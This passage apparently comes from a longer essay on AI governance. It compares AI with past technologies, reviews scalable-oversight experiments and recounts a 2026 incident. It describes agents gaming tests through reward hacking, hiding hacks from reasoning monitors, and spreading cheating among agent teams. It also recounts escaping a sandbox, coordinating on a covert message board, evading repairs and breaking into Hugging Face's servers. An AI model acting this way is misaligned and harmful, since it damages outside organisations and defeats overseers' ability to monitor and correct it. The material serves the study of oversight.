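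Enriching uranium later became easier. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States built working centrifuges, which separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the other methods. Pakistan later used centrifuges to make its first bombs. Controlling the ore could not have worked for long either. Britain and the United States held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by 1945, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolize.

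Nuclear weapons are still only partly under control. The nonproliferation regime slowed their spread but did not remove the danger that someone will use them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states and about 12,187 warheads, with slightly more in military stockpiles than a year earlier. The latest review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended in deadlock in May 2026, as those of 2015 and 2022 had (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

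Control of nuclear power developed in a more ordinary way. In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting reactors and regulating their safety. In the 1960s critics complained that its rules were too weak, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as the NRC's *Our History* describes. Two months after the NRC opened, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned for over seven hours. The fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, and the NRC responded with new fire rules. In 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, without a major release of radiation. The NRC then focused much more on operator training and on small equipment faults that can grow into large accidents.

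Nuclear reactors are relatively easy to regulate because they are few, enormous, fixed in place and slow to build. But in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI complain that onerous rules essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. They take this as proof that governments can stop a technology when they want to, though they would have preferred that governments stop a different one.

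### Aircraft and medicines

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and for the next two decades almost anyone in the United States could build an aircraft or carry passengers in one. Frequent crashes frightened customers away, so the industry's leaders asked for federal rules. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with authority over the whole airspace.

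Air crashes are terrible for the people aboard, but others can learn an unusual amount from them. They happen one at a time and leave wreckage and, since the late 1950s, flight recordings. Other aircraft of the same model can still be repaired, and regulators can ground all of them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control system, unknown to most pilots, that pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing, whose engineers knew the aircraft better than the agency did, and because of this gap in knowledge the flaw passed inspection. Regulators still grounded the model worldwide within days of the second crash, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

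American drug law took longer to develop. A 1906 act banned false labels, but companies could still sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. In 1937 a Tennessee firm sold "Elixir Sulfanilamide", an antibacterial drug dissolved in the toxic solvent diethylene glycol, which killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. Within a year Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

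The new rule protected most American families from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in around 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. From 1960 onwards, Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer handling the American application, kept sending it back for more data, at first because she was worried about nerve damage. Nobody at the agency knew about the birth defects, but the company had to prove the drug was safe and could not. In 1962, 56 years after the first federal drug law, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug works.

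Kelsey's example is the best historical answer to Dafoe's worry that an overseer may not know what questions to ask. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on the developer can prevent a harm it did not foresee. But a drug trial gives good evidence because, although the manufacturer may cheat, the drug itself acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is the only one of these cases in which the rules did not follow deaths or a bomb. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer in people. In 1974 a committee of leading researchers asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments. According to Vermeer, all university and industry laboratories complied.

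About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to restart recombinant DNA research under restrictions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, only about three years after scientists first warned of the risks.

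Circumstances explain much of the speed. Few laboratories could do the work, their researchers knew one another, and many depended on public grants that the government could withdraw. There was also little money to be made in the field yet. The danger turned out to be much smaller than scientists had feared, so the authorities were relaxing the rules by the end of the decade. Asilomar shows that researchers can agree to stop for a while, but it provides little evidence about whether their precautions would have contained something truly dangerous.

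A later attempt at restraint went worse. CRISPR, a cheaper and more precise method of editing genes, was working in human cells by 2013, and scientists soon called for a moratorium on editing embryos that would become people. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of babies from edited embryos. Other scientists had known about the project and had not stopped it. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Scientists also proposed another global moratorium, but many of their leading colleagues opposed it.

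### Which of these features AI shares

| Feature | Where it helped | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium enrichment | Disputed: advanced chips are scarce, but finished models are easy to copy |
| Visible sites | Enrichment plants, reactors, airports | Yes for the largest data centres; disputed for many small ones linked together |
| Slow production or release | Reactors, new drugs | Partly: data centres take many months to build, but new software can reach users in a day |
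| Recoverable accidents | Aircraft, drugs, reactors | Yes so far; disputed for superintelligence |
| Harm that is easy to trace | Air crashes, poisonings | Depends on the use |
| Few developers, dependent on a licence or grant | Reactors, early recombinant DNA | Few developers at the frontier, but they are rich private companies |
| No aims of its own | All four cases | Disputed |

Much of the policy debate is about the first two rows. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares computing power with uranium. Both have peaceful and harmful uses, both need expensive plants to make them usable, and both have a measurable quality, which is enrichment level for uranium and operations per watt for computing power. Belfield (2025) goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and designs international institutions around control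 of computing power.

The largest AI sites are hard to hide. They draw as much power as small cities, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations make the sites identifiable from above. A site typically costs about $29 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI (2025) calculates that 30 gigawatts of such sites would use about 5% of the average American electricity load but 90% of Britain's. Only a few countries could host several of the largest sites, and roughly the same was true of uranium enrichment in 1945.

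Dangerous AI may not always need such sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that many data centres may soon be able to train one model together, and that covert centres may be hard to find. It recommends tracking the chips instead, because so few companies make them. This would help as long as that remains true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says large training runs may stop being physically detectable within a decade, and finds that several of the tools a treaty would most need, such as meters built into chips, are still at the research stage.

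The centrifuge created a similar problem for uranium by making enrichment far cheaper and much harder to police. The treaty system still held up tolerably well, so control can survive when a chokepoint weakens. But the centrifuge was a single big jump in efficiency, whereas AI developers find ways to do more with the same computing power every year.

A bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. A kilogram of enriched uranium can go into only one bomb, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can copy them without limit. In this respect AI is closer to encryption software, which Vermeer also studied. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for years, which probably limited its spread. But determined users got it anyway, and the weakened versions that companies made for export left security flaws that people were still finding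 in 2023. Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style controls will be of limited use for AI unless there are physical things to control. Building a superintelligence probably does require such things, at least for now, but there may be none to control once someone has built one and copied it.

### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that few simply propose copying a nuclear institution. Many borrow concepts, as in a proposal that adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the computers involved. Others look for mistakes to avoid, and cite the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will reject any deal that locks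 in one country's lead. Radical plans from the 1940s also make it more respectable to propose radical plans now.

The nuclear analogy misleads when people treat it as a model for governing AI. AI has uses across the economy, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military device. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Software changes quickly and is hard to monitor, while uranium can be weighed by inspectors. There has also been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade every government that the danger is real. These differences explain much of the criticism of proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Most scholars in the review reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they accept it for some military uses.

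Hatz argues that the comparison still has value despite the differences between AI and nuclear technology, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair reason to use nuclear history to generate ideas, but it does not make that history evidence that the ideas would work. The selection of works also favours the analogy a little, because Hatz left out those that discussed it without studying a nuclear case closely or making recommendations for AI.

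The most optimistic works in the review deal with domestic safety rules and draw more on nuclear power and aviation than on nuclear weapons. They recommend, among other things, that AI developers be required to show in advance that certain risks fall below a set limit. Drug approval follows the same principle, which depends on someone being able to produce the proof.

### The case for continuity

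Narayanan and Kapoor consider such histories very common. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add mine owners, clothing factories and early aviation companies to the steamboat operators and meatpackers whose races to cut corners on safety ended under regulation. Before regulation, careless firms could undercut careful ones because customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was.

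The historical record supports the view that dangerous technologies can be brought under control, though this often happened slowly. Commercial steamboats began running in the United States in 1807, and their boilers soon began to explode. An 1838 law achieved little. Congress did not set up a serious system of federal inspectors and boiler tests until 1852, and even after that, in 1865, the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. Meatpacking reform came faster once the public was paying attention. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel set in the Chicago slaughterhouses. In both industries, people had decades to bring the dangers under control.

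Their modern example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's unit. In 2025, they did not yet draw a conclusion about Tesla, which was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Cruise's downfall shows how regulation can help. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits that month.

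Safety probably contributed to Waymo's success, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, but a comparison of only four companies cannot show how much, especially since Waymo had advantages besides caution. It grew out of a Google project that began in 2009, so it had a long head start and a very rich parent company. Transport has also had far longer to improve than social media, their example of a market that did worse. People have had over a century to work out what to expect of it, and in the early decades of the car nobody thought safety was the manufacturer's job.

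Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish nuclear weapons, which countries raced to build, from nuclear power, where there was no comparable race because a country that builds unsafe reactors mostly harms itself. They think accidents with civilian AI will likewise mostly harm the country that deploys it, so they expect no race between countries to deploy it carelessly. This is a good argument about a faulty medical system in a hospital, but it would not apply to a system that could copy itself across borders. They deal with that possibility separately, under misalignment.

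People who fear superintelligence reply that none of these technologies acted on aims of its own. A steamboat boiler, for example, could not deceive an inspector. When regulators did face deliberate evasion, it came from people, who had abilities similar to the regulators' own and could be fined or jailed. The nearest historical exceptions are living things. Bacteria have no intentions, yet they evolve resistance to antibiotics faster than companies develop new ones. The scientists at Asilomar were concerned enough about escape to design microbes that could not live outside the laboratory. That was feasible because people understood what survival outside a laboratory required, whereas bacteria have no such understanding.

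The reply succeeds only if superintelligent AI would have aims that its makers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI as an agent in its own right and call it a tool. If they are right, the success in controlling the dangers of boilers and aircraft is directly relevant to superintelligent AI, but if they are wrong, controlling such AI is a different kind of problem.

### Five tests for a break with the past

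Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests looking for signs of which kind of problem AI is becoming. The paper argues that every past upheaval, from the invention of writing to the internet, eventually became governable, and proposes five tests of whether AI is following the same course:

- **Forecastability:** Simple models relating performance to the resources used keep working in a normal transition. Abrupt failures of those models across many fields would suggest a break.
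- **Self-improvement:** A break would involve AI systems materially improving their own training or deployment without human oversight.
- **Governance:** In a normal transition, audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm. In a break, harm grows faster than oversight.
- **Resources:** AI remains bounded as long as computing power, energy and data are in short supply.
- **Absorption:** Labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years in a normal transition. In a break, change overwhelms them within months.

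Makrehchi judged in 2025 that most signs pointed to continuity, but that AI still carried a small risk of a true break. The tests are useful because they rely on what people can observe instead of on arguments about analogies. The governance test is probably the most informative because it is a direct measure of whether the old methods are working.

These tests have weaknesses as alarms, though. Makrehchi gives no thresholds, so two people could look at the same year and disagree about the result. A smooth trend is also less reassuring than the forecasting test implies, since the neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction multiply at a very predictable rate right up to the explosion. The self-improvement test covers only improvement without human oversight, so it could miss a rapid acceleration while people still nominally approved each step. By the time a system clearly failed the governance test,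 it might be too late to act on the result.

### What the survivors can know

These lessons all come from a few cases. Ord compares the history of the bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby land, which can warn of dangers but cannot serve as a map. Nor can anyone rerun the 1960s without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to see how many countries would have built the bomb. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that its precedents show that governments can adopt such measures, but not that the measures would work.

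A society can survive a few dangerous technologies even when the risk from each is high. If each had a one in five chance of destroying civilisation, a society that developed four of them would still have about a 41% chance of surviving (0.8^4), and its historians could then truthfully report that institutions had always coped.

Those historians would also be a biased sample, because a society that had failed completely would have no historians. This bias matters less for smaller disasters. Plenty of people would have survived a major reactor accident or a limited nuclear war to write about it, so the rarity of such disasters is real evidence. Survival is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody could ever have observed anything else.

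Makrehchi's list of governable upheavals includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the continents after 1492, which the paper describes as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". European states did absorb it, but in the Americas disease and conquest killed perhaps nine in ten of the inhabitants within about a century, and the Aztec and Inca states did not survive.

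## Experiments on people overseeing AI that outperforms them

Checking work is often easier than doing it. A computer can verify a proof that no living mathematician would have found, and a diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty. If most of a superintelligence's work were easier to check than to do, its overseers would not need to match its abilities. Researchers have begun to measure how much less capable an overseer can be than the AI it oversees and still catch important problems. They have no superintelligence to test people against, so most of their experiments have a weaker AI oversee a stronger one.

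### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They rate the players with the Elo system from chess, which turns a record of wins and losses into a number. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

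The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when it and the Houdini have equal ratings, a 9% chance when the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, and a 1% chance when the Houdini is rated 800 points higher.

In each game, every model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. It also has a rating for general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers they prefer. Engels and colleagues studied how skill in each role changes as general ability rises. They expected skill to stay very low until ability reaches some threshold, then rise with ability, and finally level off once more ability no longer improves results, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game followed this pattern. The researchers then moved on to four games that resemble oversight more closely.

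| Game | The Guard's job | Which role gains more from general ability | Guard's calculated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one secret killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads two debaters' arguments and picks the correct side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot sabotage hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
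| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

The percentages in the last column were not measured in actual games. They are extrapolated from lines fitted to the results, assuming the lines stay straight. Debate looks by far the safest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The figure for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic. In the games the models played, even the strongest saboteurs won only about half the time against the weakest auditors. Stronger models were no better at fooling an auditor, and did better only because more of their sabotage worked at all. That improvement has to stop once nearly every attempt works.

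Nested oversight, which uses a chain of overseers, might do better than a single overseer. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every link has to hold, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the links' chances. If an overseer beats an equally able system 99% of the time at a task, and skill at the task rises point for point with general ability, the formula gives a single overseer a 50% chance against a system 800 points more able. Two links raise the chance to 83% and five to 88%, but ten lower it to 85% because each added link can also fail. With the same gap in ability, if an overseer beats an equal only half the time, a single overseer has a 1% chance and no chain improves on it. Nesting therefore helps only if someone first finds a form of oversight that gives the overseer a large advantage.

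The study supports the governance claim in one respect, because the calculated success rates generally keep falling as the gap widens. But how fast they fall varies a lot between games, and a real overseer has some choice about which game to play. The models were also role-playing on the researchers' instructions to deceive or escape, and escaping in a story narrated by another AI is very different from actually escaping.

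### Judging research

Each of those games has a winner, but much of what managers do has no such clear result, at least not for years. One example is deciding which research to fund. Those decisions matter here because AI companies hope that AI will do much of the work of making later AI safe, and somebody will have to judge the proposals.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from one to five. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussion, and 68% afterwards for the preferences they held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs, on which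 the estimated agreement was 77%.

The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so it is hard to say which model judges best. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people, since Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

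A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the people spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web. A more basic limit is that the right answer in this test is whatever the experts preferred, and nobody has yet carried out the proposals to see which were worthwhile. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Although the test can show that AI falls short of people, it could not be used to identify an AI that had overtaken them. Anyone overseeing a superintelligence by comparing its opinions with their own would have the same difficulty.

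Models do far better when they can check their answers by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. A researcher who matches the expert's result with half the computing power for experiments is scored as having twice the "taste". The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. Leading models' taste scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

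The results of the two tests are reasonably consistent. AI has surpassed the experts at finding answers that an experiment can confirm, while people still seem better at deciding in advance which questions are worth pursuing. People can therefore still be useful as overseers, but they will have more and more results to check, from an AI that works faster and more cheaply than they do.

### When a measure stops measuring

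An overseer who cannot judge work directly can monitor something that usually accompanies good work. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The hacking is often explicit in this reasoning.

Google accidentally put this signal under pressure in a small training run that did not feed into any product, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Anyone counting only the terms would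 have concluded that the problem was going away.

The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though two small runs are weak evidence.

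The model learned to look better because training rewarded it for looking better, which does not require a clever or hostile machine. Managers of people know this problem well. Some police forces, for example, improve their crime figures by recording fewer crimes. Google could discover the problem because its staff could also find the hacks by examining the solutions directly. If work is too advanced for anyone to examine, the reassuring measure might be the only one left.

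### Managing teams of agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in large teams, which raises problems that testing one model at a time would miss. Anthropic's researchers point out that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, and that interactions between agents may outnumber all those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, with 17 trials and 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could dishonestly break its instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

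When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

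Catching and rejecting cheats, a manager's natural response, did not fully stop other agents from cheating. In one trial an AI reviewer approved only 1 cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat themselves. Adding a label that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The agents seem to have taken from the record both a kind of permission to cheat and a working method, and a rejection can withdraw only the permission.

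Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially early. In one trial, 61 of 80 agents cheated when a single cheater met no opposition. Only 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 after a second. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Over three rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% without warnings, but only to 12% when honest agents posted them.

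The cheating did not always carry over to later problems. Among agents that went on to another problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so one company's training is not reliably better than another's.

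All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most trials the experimenter planted the first cheat. Google DeepMind saw cheating spread without planting any, according to its account quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). It had 100 agents work together on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the grading, and its exploit spread through a shared library of successful work and then through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in under competitive pressure. Others objected without prompting from people. So a large group of AI agents can produce whistleblowers, at least if they haven't been trained not to object, but the designers had not assigned anyone to monitor the channel for complaints.

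These results are stronger evidence that current management is poor than evidence for the governance claim. The reviewer could recognise cheating, so the capability gap was not the problem. A competent manager could have fixed the test, separated the agents or answered the first complaint, and any of these would have helped. The experiments do weaken the hope that society could keep a powerful AI in check by having many copies monitor one another, because bad conduct can also spread among the monitors, and their errors would then occur together.

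### Where AI helps with the checking

The best evidence for the other side comes from using AI to fix faults in AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and saw the score.

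The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raises a model's rate of good behavior from 60% to 80% scores one half. They combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also kept one test back so that an agent could not succeed just by tuning its method to the tests it knew about.

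The top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching. An agent cost around $4 an hour, and a researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

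Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' best result was the luckiest of about 150. The researchers also had to exclude 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs for cheating. That share is small, but it includes only the cheating that monitoring caught.

It matters more for superintelligence that a very capable AI was correcting much weaker ones, whereas people would have to correct AI more capable than themselves. In a smaller trial closer to that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model approached the released model's scores on the same ten faults.

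The work also had to produce results that could be scored. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can delegate such work even to an AI they do not trust, because anyone can check the final score. Human researchers still have to decide which scores are worth raising. The whole approach depends on whether a safety method will keep working when the model becomes smarter, which is hard to measure with a score.

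### Two predictions from 2025

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at political forecasting or at persuading others to act against their own interest. These predictions offer a way to test their view. They allowed the trained people to work in teams with simple automated tools. They admitted that the predictions were a little vague, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

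Their reason is that people are already close to the best possible performance in these areas. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A standard way of scoring forecasts squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% will average 0.21, the best possible average, while someone who says 60% will average 0.22. If most political questions are like this, a superintelligence would be only slightly better than a good human forecaster. The argument is weakest in assuming that the 70% reflects everything anyone could know, since an AI that had read every local newspaper might have good reason to say 90%.

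On ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best language model in October 2025, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). The questions covered much more than geopolitics. The institute's simple extrapolation had models catching up around the end of 2026. The prediction is only that AI will not do *meaningfully* better than humans, so a tie would not refute it. Testing it requires seeing whether models keep improving after they catch up or level off near the human score. Results from 2025 do not settle this, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

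The prediction about persuasion looks shakier. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that earlier tests asked too little of people, such as changing an opinion or giving a £20 bonus to charity. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to the kind of test they wanted. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding tried to talk them into a particular answer. The model was more persuasive than the humans, including when it argued for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money.

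That counts against the prediction but does not refute it. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, untrained in sales or negotiation. The sums were small, and losing a few dollars by believing a false fact is very different from handing over a password or releasing a dangerous system. An experiment with high stakes would be hard to run ethically. Still, the model was already old by 2026 standards. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much more tractable if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern, but it would be risky to plan on that basis now.

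### From small gaps to large ones

The study of oversight games bases its ratings of general ability on votes by people comparing two answers, and people can only vote on differences they notice. If people could not follow a system's work, the ratings would stop being a good measure of its ability well before it stopped improving.

The study's most useful idea may be its third stage, where extra ability no longer helps. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect believe that many real tasks have such a ceiling and that people with good tools are already near it. MIRI believes that the tasks that matter for taking control have a ceiling far above human ability, if they have one. Experiments can look for these ceilings one task at a time. If increasingly capable models stopped getting better at sabotaging code or persuading people, that would be evidence for the normal-technology view, even without a superintelligence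 to test.

Failures are usually better evidence about a larger gap than successes are. An overseer that cannot manage a slightly stronger system is unlikely to manage a much stronger one, while one that succeeds against a weak system may still fail against a stronger one. The cheating in Vaid's teams could be an exception, since it might disappear with better training, as it already had in one model.

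Even success against today's models would be hard to establish to the standard of other industries. Engels and colleagues cite the American limit for nuclear reactors of less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. They ran their own wargames 50 times for each pair of models. If an overseer won all 50, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, because a system with that rate has about a one in twenty chance of no failures in 50 trials. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials with no failures, and the result would apply only to the model tested.

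## How existing laws and company rules have coped with AI incidents

Experiments on oversight leave out most of what restrains a real company, including its lawyers, customers and on-call staff. In 2026, AI models under test at several leading companies broke into other organisations' computers, and existing institutions had to respond. Their response shows how quickly institutions act, and on what information, when an AI system does something its developer did not want. It can't show whether people could control a superintelligence, because none of the models was one.

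### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. To measure its models' ability accurately, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026).

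Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these problems looked for another way to get a passing score. They left messages for one another on a shared server, found a way onto the internet and searched for clues to how the test was graded. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

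The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
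| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's on-call staff to suspicious activity | Staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 4–8 | Heavy agent activity crashed the shared server | The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| July 10–16 | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It shut the intruders out by itself and told the public on July 16 |
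| July 17 | OpenAI read about the intrusion | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19–20 | A second alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | It called Hugging Face, which had already replaced them |
| July 21–25 | OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | It told the public on July 21 and stopped all work with the main model on July 25 |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) highlights how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker during a phone call on July 20, when it asked the victim to cancel credentials that the victim had already cancelled.

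A person of ordinary intelligence could have interpreted any of the early warnings. But the people who saw the messages in May and the people who handled the crash in July had different information, which is a common cause of industrial accidents. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open in much the same way at a plant in Ohio, and the engineers' warnings about it never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

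The July repair failed in a less familiar way, because the agents worked around it. The security team rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board, but didn't understand what the board was. The tests resumed on July 8, and that day the agents set up a new board and found a new route to the internet. Three days later they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The usual approach of finding a fault, fixing it and carrying on works less well against a system that, unlike a valve, looks for ways around the repair.

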